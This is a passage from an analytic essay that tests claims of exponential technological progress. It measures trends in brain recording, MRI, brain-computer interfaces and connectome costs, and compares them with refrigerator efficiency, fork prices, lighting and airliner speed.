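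Marblestone and colleagues assumed that electrodes and their wires could fill up to 1% of the brain's volume, but called this a first guess, since nobody knew how much inserted material a brain could tolerate. The implants they cited displaced less than 0.1%.

Microscopes can record neurons without wires, but brain tissue scatters visible light within 25 to 200 micrometres. If light typically travels 100 micrometres before scattering, only one photon in 22,000 travels a millimetre without changing direction. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep, while a larval zebrafish's is only about 0.2 millimetres thick, which is why so many whole-brain recordings come from fish. Infrared pulses penetrate further, but using them to light up every neuron in a mouse brain would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments.

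These limits apply to particular methods. Marblestone and colleagues suggested putting tiny light detectors inside the brain, or engineering cells to record their own activity in DNA or RNA. The second idea seemed physically possible, but nobody had demonstrated it in neurons. Twelve years later, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that recording the activity of every neuron in a mammalian brain would remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They recommended learning to infer activity from anatomy instead, because researchers can image preserved tissue as slowly as they need to.

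### MRI and the cost of a smaller voxel

MRI needs no implant, added gene or hole in the skull, so it is the only one of these methods that researchers can use freely on healthy people. A strong magnet slightly aligns the hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, a radio pulse disturbs them, and the scanner detects the faint radio signal they give off. The image is made up of voxels, three-dimensional pixels that each represent a small box of tissue.

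Halving the edge of a cubic voxel divides its volume by eight. It then contains an eighth of the water and gives an eighth of the signal, while the noise stays about the same. The operator can compensate by repeating the measurement and averaging. After n repeats the signal has added up n-fold but the random noise only √n-fold, so the ratio of signal to noise improves by √n. Recovering a factor of eight takes 8² = 64 repeats. In general,

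signal-to-noise ratio ∝ a³ × √t

where a is the voxel's edge and t is the scanning time. At a given field strength and image quality, the time needed rises as 1/a⁶. A five-minute scan at half the voxel size would take 5 hours and 20 minutes, and a person would have to keep still throughout.

A stronger magnet is the main way around this, because it increases the signal. Field strength, measured in tesla, has risen as follows:

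| Field | Milestone in human scanning |
|---|---|
| 1.5 tesla | common in hospitals from the mid-1980s |
| 4 tesla | among the first functional MRI experiments, early 1990s |
| 7 tesla | first research scanners, around 1999 |
| 10.5 tesla | installed in 2013, approved for use on people in 2017 |
| 11.7 tesla | reached full field in 2019, first people scanned in 2023 |

MRI field strength has not grown exponentially, because its percentage growth has fallen sharply. It rose from 4 to 7 tesla at a rate that would double it in about nine years, but from 7 to 11.7 tesla at a rate that would take about 32 years to double it. Since 1999 it has gained only about 0.2 tesla a year, less than half as much as in the 1990s.

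The 11.7-tesla scanner, Iseult, shows why. *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI* describes five years of research and prototypes followed by seven years of manufacturing. The magnet weighs 132 tonnes and contains 182 kilometres of superconducting wire, which the operators keep at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero. The French project began in 2001 and scanned its first volunteers 22 years later, whereas Kurzweil's forecast allowed for about a dozen generations of technology in 30 years. The most common ultra-high-field scanners are still 7-tesla models, of which *Germany’s journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* reports more than 100.

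*In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) compares images taken at three field strengths, each in 4 minutes and 17 seconds with slices 1 millimetre thick. The pixels were 0.5 millimetres wide at 3 tesla, 0.325 at 7 tesla and 0.2 at 11.7 tesla. Between 3 and 11.7 tesla, the field strength rose by a factor of 3.9 and the voxel volume fell by a factor of 6.25. If the usable signal grows as a power of the field, the exponent is ln 6.25 / ln 3.9, or about 1.35. Halving the edge of a cubic voxel without a longer scan would then take a field 4.7 times as strong, or about 55 tesla if Iseult is the starting point.

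Resolution has improved faster than field strength, thanks to better receivers and scanning methods. Hospital images in the mid-1980s typically had pixels about 1 millimetre wide and slices 5 to 10 millimetres thick. Iseult's voxels are 125 to 250 times smaller in volume, so volume has halved about every five years and length about every 15. These rates overstate MRI's progress, because they compare ordinary hospital scanners with the best research machine. Two endpoints can't show whether the improvement was exponential, but they do rule out anything close to Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

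Functional MRI shows the brain at work, unlike anatomical scans, but it does so indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) reports the first functional scans of the whole human brain at 11.7 tesla. The team imaged four people at a resolution of 1.2 millimetres, with a new image every 2.12 seconds. Earlier attempts on two volunteers had failed to show even the default mode network, a well-known pattern of activity in people at rest. The team had to suppress vibrations in the scanner and correct for head movements. Head movements had also spoiled about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans in the 2024 study.

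At a resolution of 1.2 millimetres, most of the remaining noise came from the volunteers' bodies, from sources such as breathing and pulse. This noise grows with the signal, so a stronger magnet helps less than the simple formula suggests. For the same reason, shrinking the voxels at first reduces the signal-to-noise ratio less than the formula suggests. Researchers are working on a 14-tesla scanner, but its field will be only 20% stronger than Iseult's.

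A 1.2-millimetre voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons on average. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that MRI based on water can't resolve details smaller than about 40 micrometres, because the water molecules drift during the measurement. They also estimated that it can't resolve changes faster than about a tenth of a second. A 40-micrometre voxel would still contain about five neurons. Its edge would be a thirtieth as long as in the functional scans, so by the rule above, scanning would take 30⁶, or about 730 million, times as long. At Iseult's field strength, a single image would take 49 years.

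### Typing and talking through an implant

Brain-computer interfaces put brain recordings to practical use. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann used them as an example of careless extrapolation. He wrote that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute from their brains in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech.

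The forecast doesn't follow from its own numbers. A 20-fold rise in four years means the rate doubled every 11 months. People speak at about 160 words a minute, which is 6,400 bits a minute at five letters a word and Nordmann's eight bits a letter. That is 160 times the 2006 rate, or 7.3 doublings, so continued exponential growth would have reached the speed of speech around 2013. Linear growth would have reached only about 170 bits a minute, or four words, by 2020.

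The outcome fell between the two, and Nordmann was right to reject the forecast. Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface* gives the record before 2023 as 18 words a minute, so the best interfaces in 2020 were at most a ninth as fast as speech.

Brown University (2023) reported that electrodes implanted in the cortex of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, let her produce 62 words a minute on a screen by trying to speak. Scimex's *New records in brain-computer interfaces set* describes a second system from 2023, with electrodes on the surface of the brain, that reached 78 words a minute, about half the speed of speech. The rate in 2006 was one word a minute, so it rose 78-fold in 17 years, doubling every 2.7 years. Progress was fast, but each doubling took about three times as long as the enthusiasts' two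 data points implied.

Very little of this gain came from recording more of the brain. The implant in the 2006 trials of BrainGate, an American research consortium, had 96 electrodes. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) describes a later implant with 256, 2.7 times as many. The rest of the gain came mainly from software that learned to decode the signals and from placing electrodes in areas that control speech.

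Researchers have also recently tried to make the devices practical. In June 2026 researchers published a test of a speech interface in a user's home, described in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Another team's implant lets paralysed people type at about 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. This is slower than the speech systems but fast for an interface that decodes intended typing movements.

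Nordmann objected mainly that sending each bit took intense concentration, which made the process much more tedious than talking. Speech interfaces have partly overcome this, since users try to say the words instead of selecting letters one at a time. But the electrodes pick up the commands that the brain sends to the lips, tongue and larynx, so users still have to attempt every word, which naturally limits them to the speed of ordinary speech. To go faster, researchers would have to decode thoughts before they become words, and as Nordmann wrote, they would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain activity.

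## Mapping preserved brains: the cost and size of connectomes

Preserved tissue doesn't move or overheat, so scanning it avoids most of the limits on recording from living brains. But the scans show only anatomy. They are used to make a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Progress in this kind of brain scanning depends on the cost of a map and the size of the brain it can cover.

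### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers first fix the brain, which means filling it with chemicals that hold its structure in place as the animal dies. They then remove it and usually stain it with heavy metals, which make cell membranes visible under an electron microscope.

The next step is to slice the tissue or expand it. A normal light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, while the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Electron microscopes can resolve them, but only in a very thin layer. Researchers therefore cut the brain into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or they repeatedly image the surface of a block and shave off a thin layer. In expansion microscopy, they instead embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water. Routine methods enlarge it 4 to 16 times, and some newer ones 40 times, so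 a light microscope can resolve much finer detail.

Tracing every connection requires images with voxels about 10 to 20 nanometres wide. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts at a single pixel and finds all the other pixels in the same object, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone*. The software can make a split error, breaking one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, joining two neurons into one. People look for and correct these errors, a step called proofreading.

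Even rare errors cause trouble, because axons are long. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, a 1-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 images. If the software goes wrong in each image with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is

P = (1 − ε)^50,000

With one error per 100,000 images, P is 61%. With one per 10,000, it is below 1%. Many axons are several millimetres long.

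### From tracing by hand to proofreading

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The project took about 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons in coloured ink on printed images instead. Decades later, manual tracing in early large reconstructions still took about 11 hours per neuron.

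Once software could do most of the tracing, proofreading became the main expense. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) adapts estimates from the research charity Wellcome to put the cost of mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes at $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne, who runs the nonprofit E11 Bio, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but by these figures it is between 86% and 95%.

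The labour required is also uncertain. Wellcome's *Scaling Connectomics* says that proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years, while *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives 300,000 as a lower estimate from the same Wellcome project. In either case, the work would take thousands of people decades.

With newer software, proofreading may no longer be the largest cost. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the latest methods bring proofreading costs down to about those of imaging, though this is mostly a projection for future maps. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger still called human checking the most time-consuming step (*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*).

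### Two short records of progress

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of each neuron in a connectome, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, in 2025 dollars. It fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. This is a 165-fold drop in 39 years, so the halving time is

T = 39 × ln 2 / ln 165 ≈ 5.3 years

or a fall of about 12% a year.

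The adult fruit fly falls between these two. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* puts the cost of the 2024 map of a female fly's brain at more than $40 million for about 140,000 neurons, or roughly $290 per neuron.

The size of complete maps has grown at a similar average rate:

| Year | Complete map | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | roundworm | 302 |
| 2023 | fruit fly larva | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | adult female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 |
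| 2026 | adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 |

The male fly connectome, published in September 2026 by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners, is the largest so far. It contains 125 million connections and took about a decade to complete. According to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, all of it comes from a single fly, whereas White's team had to combine images from several worms.

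From 1986 to 2026 the record number of neurons in a connectome rose 550-fold, doubling every 4.4 years on average, but growth was very uneven. The record rose tenfold in the first 37 years, doubling every 11 years, then almost 50-fold in about a year. Since then it has grown by less than a fifth, and some of that comes from including the nerve cord.

An exponential fitted to either record is weak evidence of a trend, because both records have very few points and compare different species. Neurons also differ in how hard they are to trace, and those of larval zebrafish are small, so cost per neuron isn't a consistent unit. The $100 figure for zebrafish is an estimate for unfinished work. Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread zebrafish map as "upcoming" in September 2026.

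Comparing neurons of one general type gives better evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal cell, a large and difficult type of neuron, took about 40 hours in a sample of mouse cortex. At $10 an hour, this cost $400. In a later sample from another part of the mouse brain, proofreading such axons was about five times as efficient, which suggests a cost of around $80 for a new cortical sample. This is progress, but the researchers warn that a precise historical trend can't yet be established because of differences in data quality, computing power and the neurons chosen.

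### What a mouse or human map would cost

A short summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Starting from $100 in 2025, the cost would have to halve about every nine months, seven times as fast as it has since 1986. At the historical rate, it would reach $1 around 2060. By comparison, the price-performance of AI accelerators doubles about every 1.7 years.

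The difference greatly affects the cost of mapping a whole brain. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human | Year, halving every 5.3 years | Year, halving every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion | 2025 | 2025 |
| $14 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion | 2040 | 2027 |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion | 2060 | 2030 |

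The summary uses $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain as the budgets at which mapping them might become possible. A human map would fit within that budget if it cost about $1.16 per neuron.

According to Balwit, Wellcome projects that mapping a mouse brain would take 15 years and cost about $10 billion, or $143 per neuron. This is close to the $7 billion in the table, but partly by luck, because a mouse brain has much more tissue per neuron than a larval zebrafish brain. The fish's brain has about 100,000 neurons in about 0.08 cubic millimetres, so at $100 per neuron its map costs $10 million. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives volumes of about 500 cubic millimetres for a mouse brain and 1.2 million for a human brain. If costs rose with volume, a mouse map would cost $63 billion and a human map $150 trillion,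 more than the world economy produces in a year. These are not forecasts, since large projects should be cheaper per cubic millimetre, but they show that the cost per neuron for a fish can't simply be applied to mammals.

Researchers have so far mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections that software detected. Its share of the brain is

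1 / 500 = 0.2%

and people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of its neurons by 2025.

The largest human sample, which a surgeon removed during an operation for epilepsy, has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. With a brain volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the share is

1.05 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00009%

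or a little less than one part in a million. The first figure is about right for a large brain, and the second is nearly 90 times too small. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people had proofread 104 when the team released the data.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 20 of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, could image a mouse brain in four years of continuous work. Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 of them. The human brain images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Newer compression methods could shrink them 128-fold without harming the later tracing, so storage is a more manageable problem than imaging.

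### What could make maps cheaper

Three technologies might make costs fall faster than they have since 1986.

PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google and Janelia, finds several ways to join fragments of neurons, then evaluates which of the resulting shapes are plausible. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, it raised proofreading throughput to as much as 84 times earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. If the full gain carried over, the 300,000 person-years in Rieger and colleagues' calculation would fall to about 3,600.

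Rieger and colleagues then improved PATHFINDER by training part of it on millions of artificial neuron fragments. The number of errors fell by 4.4%, from 0.79 to 0.76 per millimetre of axon, which would save about 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain. The error rate is still high for a whole brain, because a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, and each kilometre would have about 760,000 errors.

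Better tracing alone can't bring the cost to $1 per neuron. If PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times cheaper than Payne estimated, it would cost $80–250 million, but imaging, alignment and tracing would still cost $1.1 billion, for a total of about $17–19 per neuron. Even if proofreading were free, the other steps would cost $16 per neuron, so they would have to become 16 times cheaper to reach $1.

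Expansion microscopy could reduce the cost of imaging. In 2025 a team demonstrated LICONN, a method that expands brain tissue enough to trace its neurons with a standard light microscope. Its accuracy was comparable to that of electron microscopy, and it can show which proteins are present at each connection. But the microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Faster light microscopes exist, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that combining them with LICONN's tissue preparation could match the speed of electron microscopy. Nobody has yet used this combination to image a whole mammalian brain at this resolution.

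E11 Bio is trying to avoid most proofreading with a method called PRISM, which gives neurons protein barcodes. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. They expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to reveal the combination, so software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same neuron. With 18 proteins, each either present or absent, there are

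2¹⁸ = 262,144

possible barcodes. In a mouse brain, each would be shared by about 270 neurons on average. Sharing is tolerable if the neurons are far apart, since software can also use their positions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 proteins, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion or so neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood, but a complete map requires reaching nearly all of them. The proteins must also spread along the whole axon, or its far end will appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

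In December 2024, Payne forecast that this approach could make a mouse connectome 100 times cheaper within five years. Balwit gives E11 Bio's target as $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. The plan requires the volume of tissue mapped and the number of barcodes to grow about tenfold every year. Payne also expects imaging to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, and tracing to cost between a tenth and a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate. Applied to his breakdown, these savings would reduce the total to $38–110 million, excluding proofreading. The target is therefore arithmetically possible, but only if nearly every part of the plan works. Payne is forecasting the success of his own organisation's technology, and nine months later Zanichelli and colleagues described PRISM as unproven at scale. The next mouse projects were then aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain.

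### Why a map is not yet a working brain

The most direct way to carry out Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds to its inputs. The neurotechnologist Patrick Mineault, whom Balwit quotes, points out that a connection's shape doesn't always reveal its strength.

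The worm is the best test of what researchers can do with a connectome, because they have had the worm's for 40 years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the animal, began in 2011 and has reproduced basic crawling. BAAIWorm (2024) links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and can reproduce the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical. It covers only that kind of behaviour and includes 136 of the roughly 300 neurons. Its makers checked their models of individual neurons against electrical recordings from only five neurons, and they adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

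The wiring map leaves out some of the ways the worm's neurons signal to each other. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. These include neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can affect behaviour for seconds or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that accounts for them. Up to half of the connections also vary from one worm to another.

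Another approach is to learn the worm's dynamics directly from recordings. One group trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the best network could predict further activity for up to about 20 seconds. If more data keeps reducing the errors at the rate the group observed, the method would need about 8,400 worms to predict 180 time steps, or roughly two minutes.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Models built from its connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, and another has reproduced activity in its visual system. The worm may also be unusually difficult to model, since many of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes and it relies heavily on signals outside the wiring. So although a complete map wasn't enough for the worm, maps of other brains may be more informative.

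To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to infer almost all of its activity from its structure. They hope to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. Google has released preliminary data on both the activity and the wiring of a single larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

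Nobody knows how much structural detail that inference would need. If the wiring and a few protein markers are enough, the cost of a connectome is a reasonable measure of how far away emulation is. If emulation also requires the receptors at every connection, the neuropeptides and the rules by which connections change, it is further away by an unknown number of doublings, and nobody can predict its date from a trend in cost per neuron.

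## Refrigerators, forks and other ordinary technologies

Advocates of a singularity cite chips and brain scanners because their arguments depend on them, so these are not a representative sample of technology. Comparing them with ordinary goods, such as refrigerators and forks, shows whether their rate of improvement is unusual. If most goods improve slowly or not at all, there is no general law of accelerating technology, and advocates have to make their case one technology at a time. Kurzweil's law covers only information technologies, so slow improvement in refrigerators doesn't refute it, but people often repeat the claim as if it applied to all technology.

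### Forty years of refrigerators

Refrigerators have unusually good records because governments regulate how much electricity they use. The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Refrigerator-Freezer Sizes and Energy Factors (Shipment-Weighted Averages)* (2012), an American government table, gives the average energy use and adjusted volume of new models. Adjusted volume counts each cubic foot of freezer as 1.63 cubic feet, since freezers need more energy. In 1972 the average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year to cool 18.2 cubic feet. In 2010 it used 462 kWh to cool 22.5 cubic feet. Dividing volume by energy gives a measure of efficiency, and the ratio between the two years is

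(22.5 / 462) / (18.2 / 1,726) ≈ 4.6

That is growth of 4.1% a year, or one doubling in 17 years, but progress was far from steady:

| Period | New standards taking effect | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1980 | California, from 1977 | 4.8% | 15 years |
| 1980–1990 | California, 1987; federal, 1990 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 1990–1995 | federal, 1993 | 6.6% | 11 years |
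| 1995–2000 | none | 0.2% | over 300 years |
| 2000–2002 | federal, 2001 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 2002–2010 | none | 1.7% | 42 years |

Progress seems to have stayed slow after 2010. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a group that campaigns for efficiency rules, says new refrigerators use a quarter of the energy of 1972 models and offer almost 30% more volume. That makes them about 5.2 times as efficient as the 1972 models, up from 4.6 times in 2010. If these figures describe the mid-2020s, efficiency has improved by less than 1% a year since 2010, though both figures are too round to give a precise rate.

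The trend differs in other countries. In Canada, average refrigerator energy use fell by only 1.2% a year from 2010 to 2016, then stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2020 under a new test, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Energy Consumption of Refrigerators*. Most types continued to improve, and the average stayed flat partly because of a shift to larger models. In New Zealand, the average for refrigerators and freezers together halved from 613 kWh in 2002 to 306 kWh in 2024, according to Figure.NZ's *Average energy consumption of fridges, fridge-freezers and freezers sold in New Zealand*. It fell by 4.4% a year after 2020, faster than over the whole period.

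The American record also looks better because it starts near the worst year. DiMascio reports in *How your refrigerator has kept its cool over 40 years* that average energy use rose from less than 400 kWh in 1947 to more than 1,800 in 1974. A new refrigerator in 2010 therefore used more electricity than one from 1947, although it was much larger and did more. Someone plotting energy use in 1974 would have found it growing exponentially, doubling about every 12 years.

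Prices have fallen more slowly than efficiency has risen. A typical refrigerator cost about $1,300 in the 1970s after adjusting for inflation, according to the Department of Energy's *Refrigerator Standards Save Consumers $ Billions* (2013). *Better Appliances* (Mauer, deLaski and colleagues, 2013) found that the real price fell by 35% between 1987 and 2010, which is 1.9% a year, or a halving time of 37 years. DiMascio reports that prices fell by two-thirds over about 40 years. If that period began around 1972, prices fell by more than 4% a year before 1987, so the decline in prices slowed too.

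Average prices don't account for improvements in quality, however. Bottom-freezer refrigerators, for example, were 1% of the models on sale in 1987 and nearly a third in 2012. *A retrospective investigation of energy efficiency standards* (Van Buskirk, 2014) used price indices that adjust for quality and found that prices began to fall faster around 1995, relative to the number of refrigerators sold.

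Even by a generous measure, refrigerators have improved much more slowly than chips. Van Buskirk estimates that the least efficient model on the market became 4% more efficient each year while its price fell by 2.5% a year. Multiplying the two gains gives an improvement of 6.7% a year, a doubling time of nearly 11 years, compared with 1.7 years for the price-performance of AI accelerators.

### Regulation or technology?

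The gains in the table cluster around the dates of new standards. On a logarithmic scale, 82% of the improvement between 1990 and 2010 came in seven years (1990–1995 and 2000–2002). In the five years between those periods, manufacturers sold larger refrigerators that were hardly any more efficient.

But a standard can only require what engineers know how to build. In 2000 the best model in the government table used 523 kWh a year, while the average new refrigerator used 704. By 2002, after the new standard took effect, the average had fallen to 520. The standard had made nearly everyone buy a refrigerator about as efficient as the best model of 2000. Between 1995 and 2010 the efficiency of the best models rose by about 3.9% a year, though the method of choosing them changed during that period. This rate is probably the better estimate of how fast the technology improved. Standards largely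 determined when ordinary buyers got the benefit.

The two effects are hard to separate completely, because a rule can also encourage invention. Van Buskirk looked for the year in which the lifetime cost of a refrigerator, including electricity, began to fall faster. The best fit was 1977, the year California's first standard took effect. This is only a correlation, and the energy crisis of the 1970s had also given people a reason to save electricity. But the faster decline continued while real electricity prices fell from 1983 to 2002, so high electricity prices can't be the whole explanation.

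Van Buskirk estimated that the extra cost of a fixed improvement in refrigerator efficiency fell by about 19% a year between 1987 and 2010, halving in less than four years. That is roughly the pace of improvement in computing. The figures are based on engineers' estimates rather than shop prices, and the extra cost is only a small part of what a buyer pays. An advocate who plotted only that cost could make refrigerators look like an accelerating technology, even though they improved slowly overall.

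Federal standards for refrigerators have required smaller improvements over time. Mauer and colleagues report that the 1993 and 2001 standards each cut permitted energy use by about 30%. The 2014 standard cut it by 20–25%, and the one adopted for 2029 and 2030 would cut it by 10–15%. The gaps between standards have also grown, so the required improvement fell from 4.4% a year between 1993 and 2001 to about 2% a year between 2001 and 2014, and no more than 1% a year between 2014 and 2030.

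The savings in electricity have shrunk even more. According to BuildingGreen's *New Refrigerator Standards*, the 2001 standard cut the electricity use of a 22-cubic-foot refrigerator by about 232 kWh a year, from 767 to about 535. A cut of 10–15% from today's average would save only 40 to 65 kWh a year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) estimates that the buyer of an ordinary top-freezer model would save a net $51 over its life. Each further doubling of efficiency saves half as much electricity as the last, so buyers have less and less reason to pay for steady exponential progress.

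### The thermodynamic ceiling

A refrigerator uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. The second law of thermodynamics limits how much heat it can move with each unit of work:

maximum = T_cold / (T_hot − T_cold)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For food at 4 °C in a kitchen at 22 °C, this gives

277 / (295 − 277) ≈ 15.4

An ideal machine would therefore move about 15 units of heat per unit of work. Compressors in household refrigerators typically move 1.5 to 2. That leaves room for about three doublings in efficiency, far fewer than computer chips have left before they reach their thermodynamic limit.

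The practical room for improvement is smaller than that. Many household models cool both compartments with one compressor, which has to reach freezer temperatures. At −18 °C the maximum is 255 / (295 − 255), or about 6.4, less than two doublings above a compressor that moves 2 units. The refrigerant must also get colder than the food to absorb heat and hotter than the kitchen to release it, which widens the temperature gap and lowers the maximum further.

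Better insulation would also save energy, because most of the heat a refrigerator removes has leaked in through its walls and doors. A refrigerator with no leaks that only had to cool 5 kilograms of food a day, mostly water, from 22 °C to 4 °C would remove about 0.1 kWh of heat a day. An ideal machine could do this with 2.5 kWh of electricity a year. The 2010 average was 462 kWh, so by this measure efficiency could double between seven and eight more times.

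Nobody will get close to that, because insulation takes up space. Most refrigerators have to fit standard widths, as the Department of Energy points out, so thicker foam leaves less room for food. Vacuum panels insulate better than foam of the same thickness, but they are fragile, and any leak eventually ruins them.

The slowdown since 2002 nevertheless began well short of any physical limit. The most efficient model of about average size in 2010 used 311 kWh, a third less than the average, but most buyers chose other models.

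### What would a better fork do?

There seems to be no standard long-run data series on the price or performance of forks, so this case depends on reasoning rather than measurement. A fork has to pick up food, survive washing and feel comfortable in the hand. Designers can make it lighter, stronger or more attractive, but a stainless steel fork already lasts for decades, and chewing, rather than the fork, usually limits how fast people eat. It is difficult to say what a fork with twice the performance would be.

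A fork's price can still fall through cheaper steel, better machines or larger factories. But suppose a fork sells for $1 and contains 50 grams of steel at $3 a kilogram, or 15 cents' worth. Even if manufacturing, transport and selling all became free, the price could fall only to 15 cents, which is fewer than three halvings. Lowering it further would require cheaper steel or less of it, and a fork made with very little steel would bend.

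If someone found a way to make forks for a thousandth of the price, households would save a few dollars and might worry less about losing forks, but they would not buy a thousand times as many.

### Cheap light and slow aircraft

The price of light shows that even a slow exponential can produce a large change if it lasts long enough. Nordhaus, who built the long series on the cost of computing, also estimated the price of light since 1800. In 1992 dollars, 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in a little over an hour, cost about $4.30 in 1800 and 0.12 cents in 1992. The price fell about 3,500-fold over those 192 years, but the gain was only 4.3% a year, with a halving time of 16 years. That is about as fast as refrigerators improved, though it lasted five times as long.

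The history of lighting also fits Kurzweil's picture of successive technologies, since people moved from candles to oil, gas and electric bulbs, most recently LEDs. New bulbs use about 85% less energy than those on sale when the first national standards were set, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Appliance Efficiency Standards Lower Bills in Every State* (2026). But no later technology can improve efficiency indefinitely, because the eye responds only so strongly to a given amount of light energy. A perfect source of good white light would give roughly 300 lumens per watt, and an ordinary LED bulb already gives around 100, so fewer than two doublings remain.

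The cruising speed of passenger aircraft grew at a similar rate and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900, an increase of 4.7% a year. If that growth had continued, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 kilometres an hour, but the Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, also cruises at about 900.

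Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising altitude, so going faster was expensive. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per seat than ordinary jets, and too few passengers would pay for the hours it saved. Airlines and manufacturers instead made flights cheaper and safer.

### When people have enough

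Progress in a technology can slow because of a physical limit or a lack of demand, and the two have different consequences for a forecast. Engineers can sometimes get around a physical limit by changing the method, as they did when LEDs replaced glowing filaments, although no refrigerator can get around the limit on how efficiently heat can be moved. Where people already have enough, and forks are the clearest case, a new method may bring little further progress even if it works, because few people will pay for it. Both causes held back aircraft speed, since physical limits made faster flight more expensive and passengers were unwilling to pay the extra.

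Refrigerators are still improving, but slowly, partly because of demand. The prices of many goods fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern economists call an experience curve. For refrigerators, the Department of Energy puts this fall at 39.4%, based on prices from 1981 to 2022. That is steep, but each doubling takes a long time. A price that falls by 2.5% a year implies that the total doubles about every 20 years.

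The total grows slowly because nearly every household already has a refrigerator, and the average one lasts 14.3 years. Manufacturers mostly sell replacements, plus some units for new homes and for people who want a second. If demand had instead grown fast enough to double the total every two years, the same experience curve would give

1 − (1 − 0.394)^(1/2) ≈ 22%

a year, and prices would halve in less than three years.

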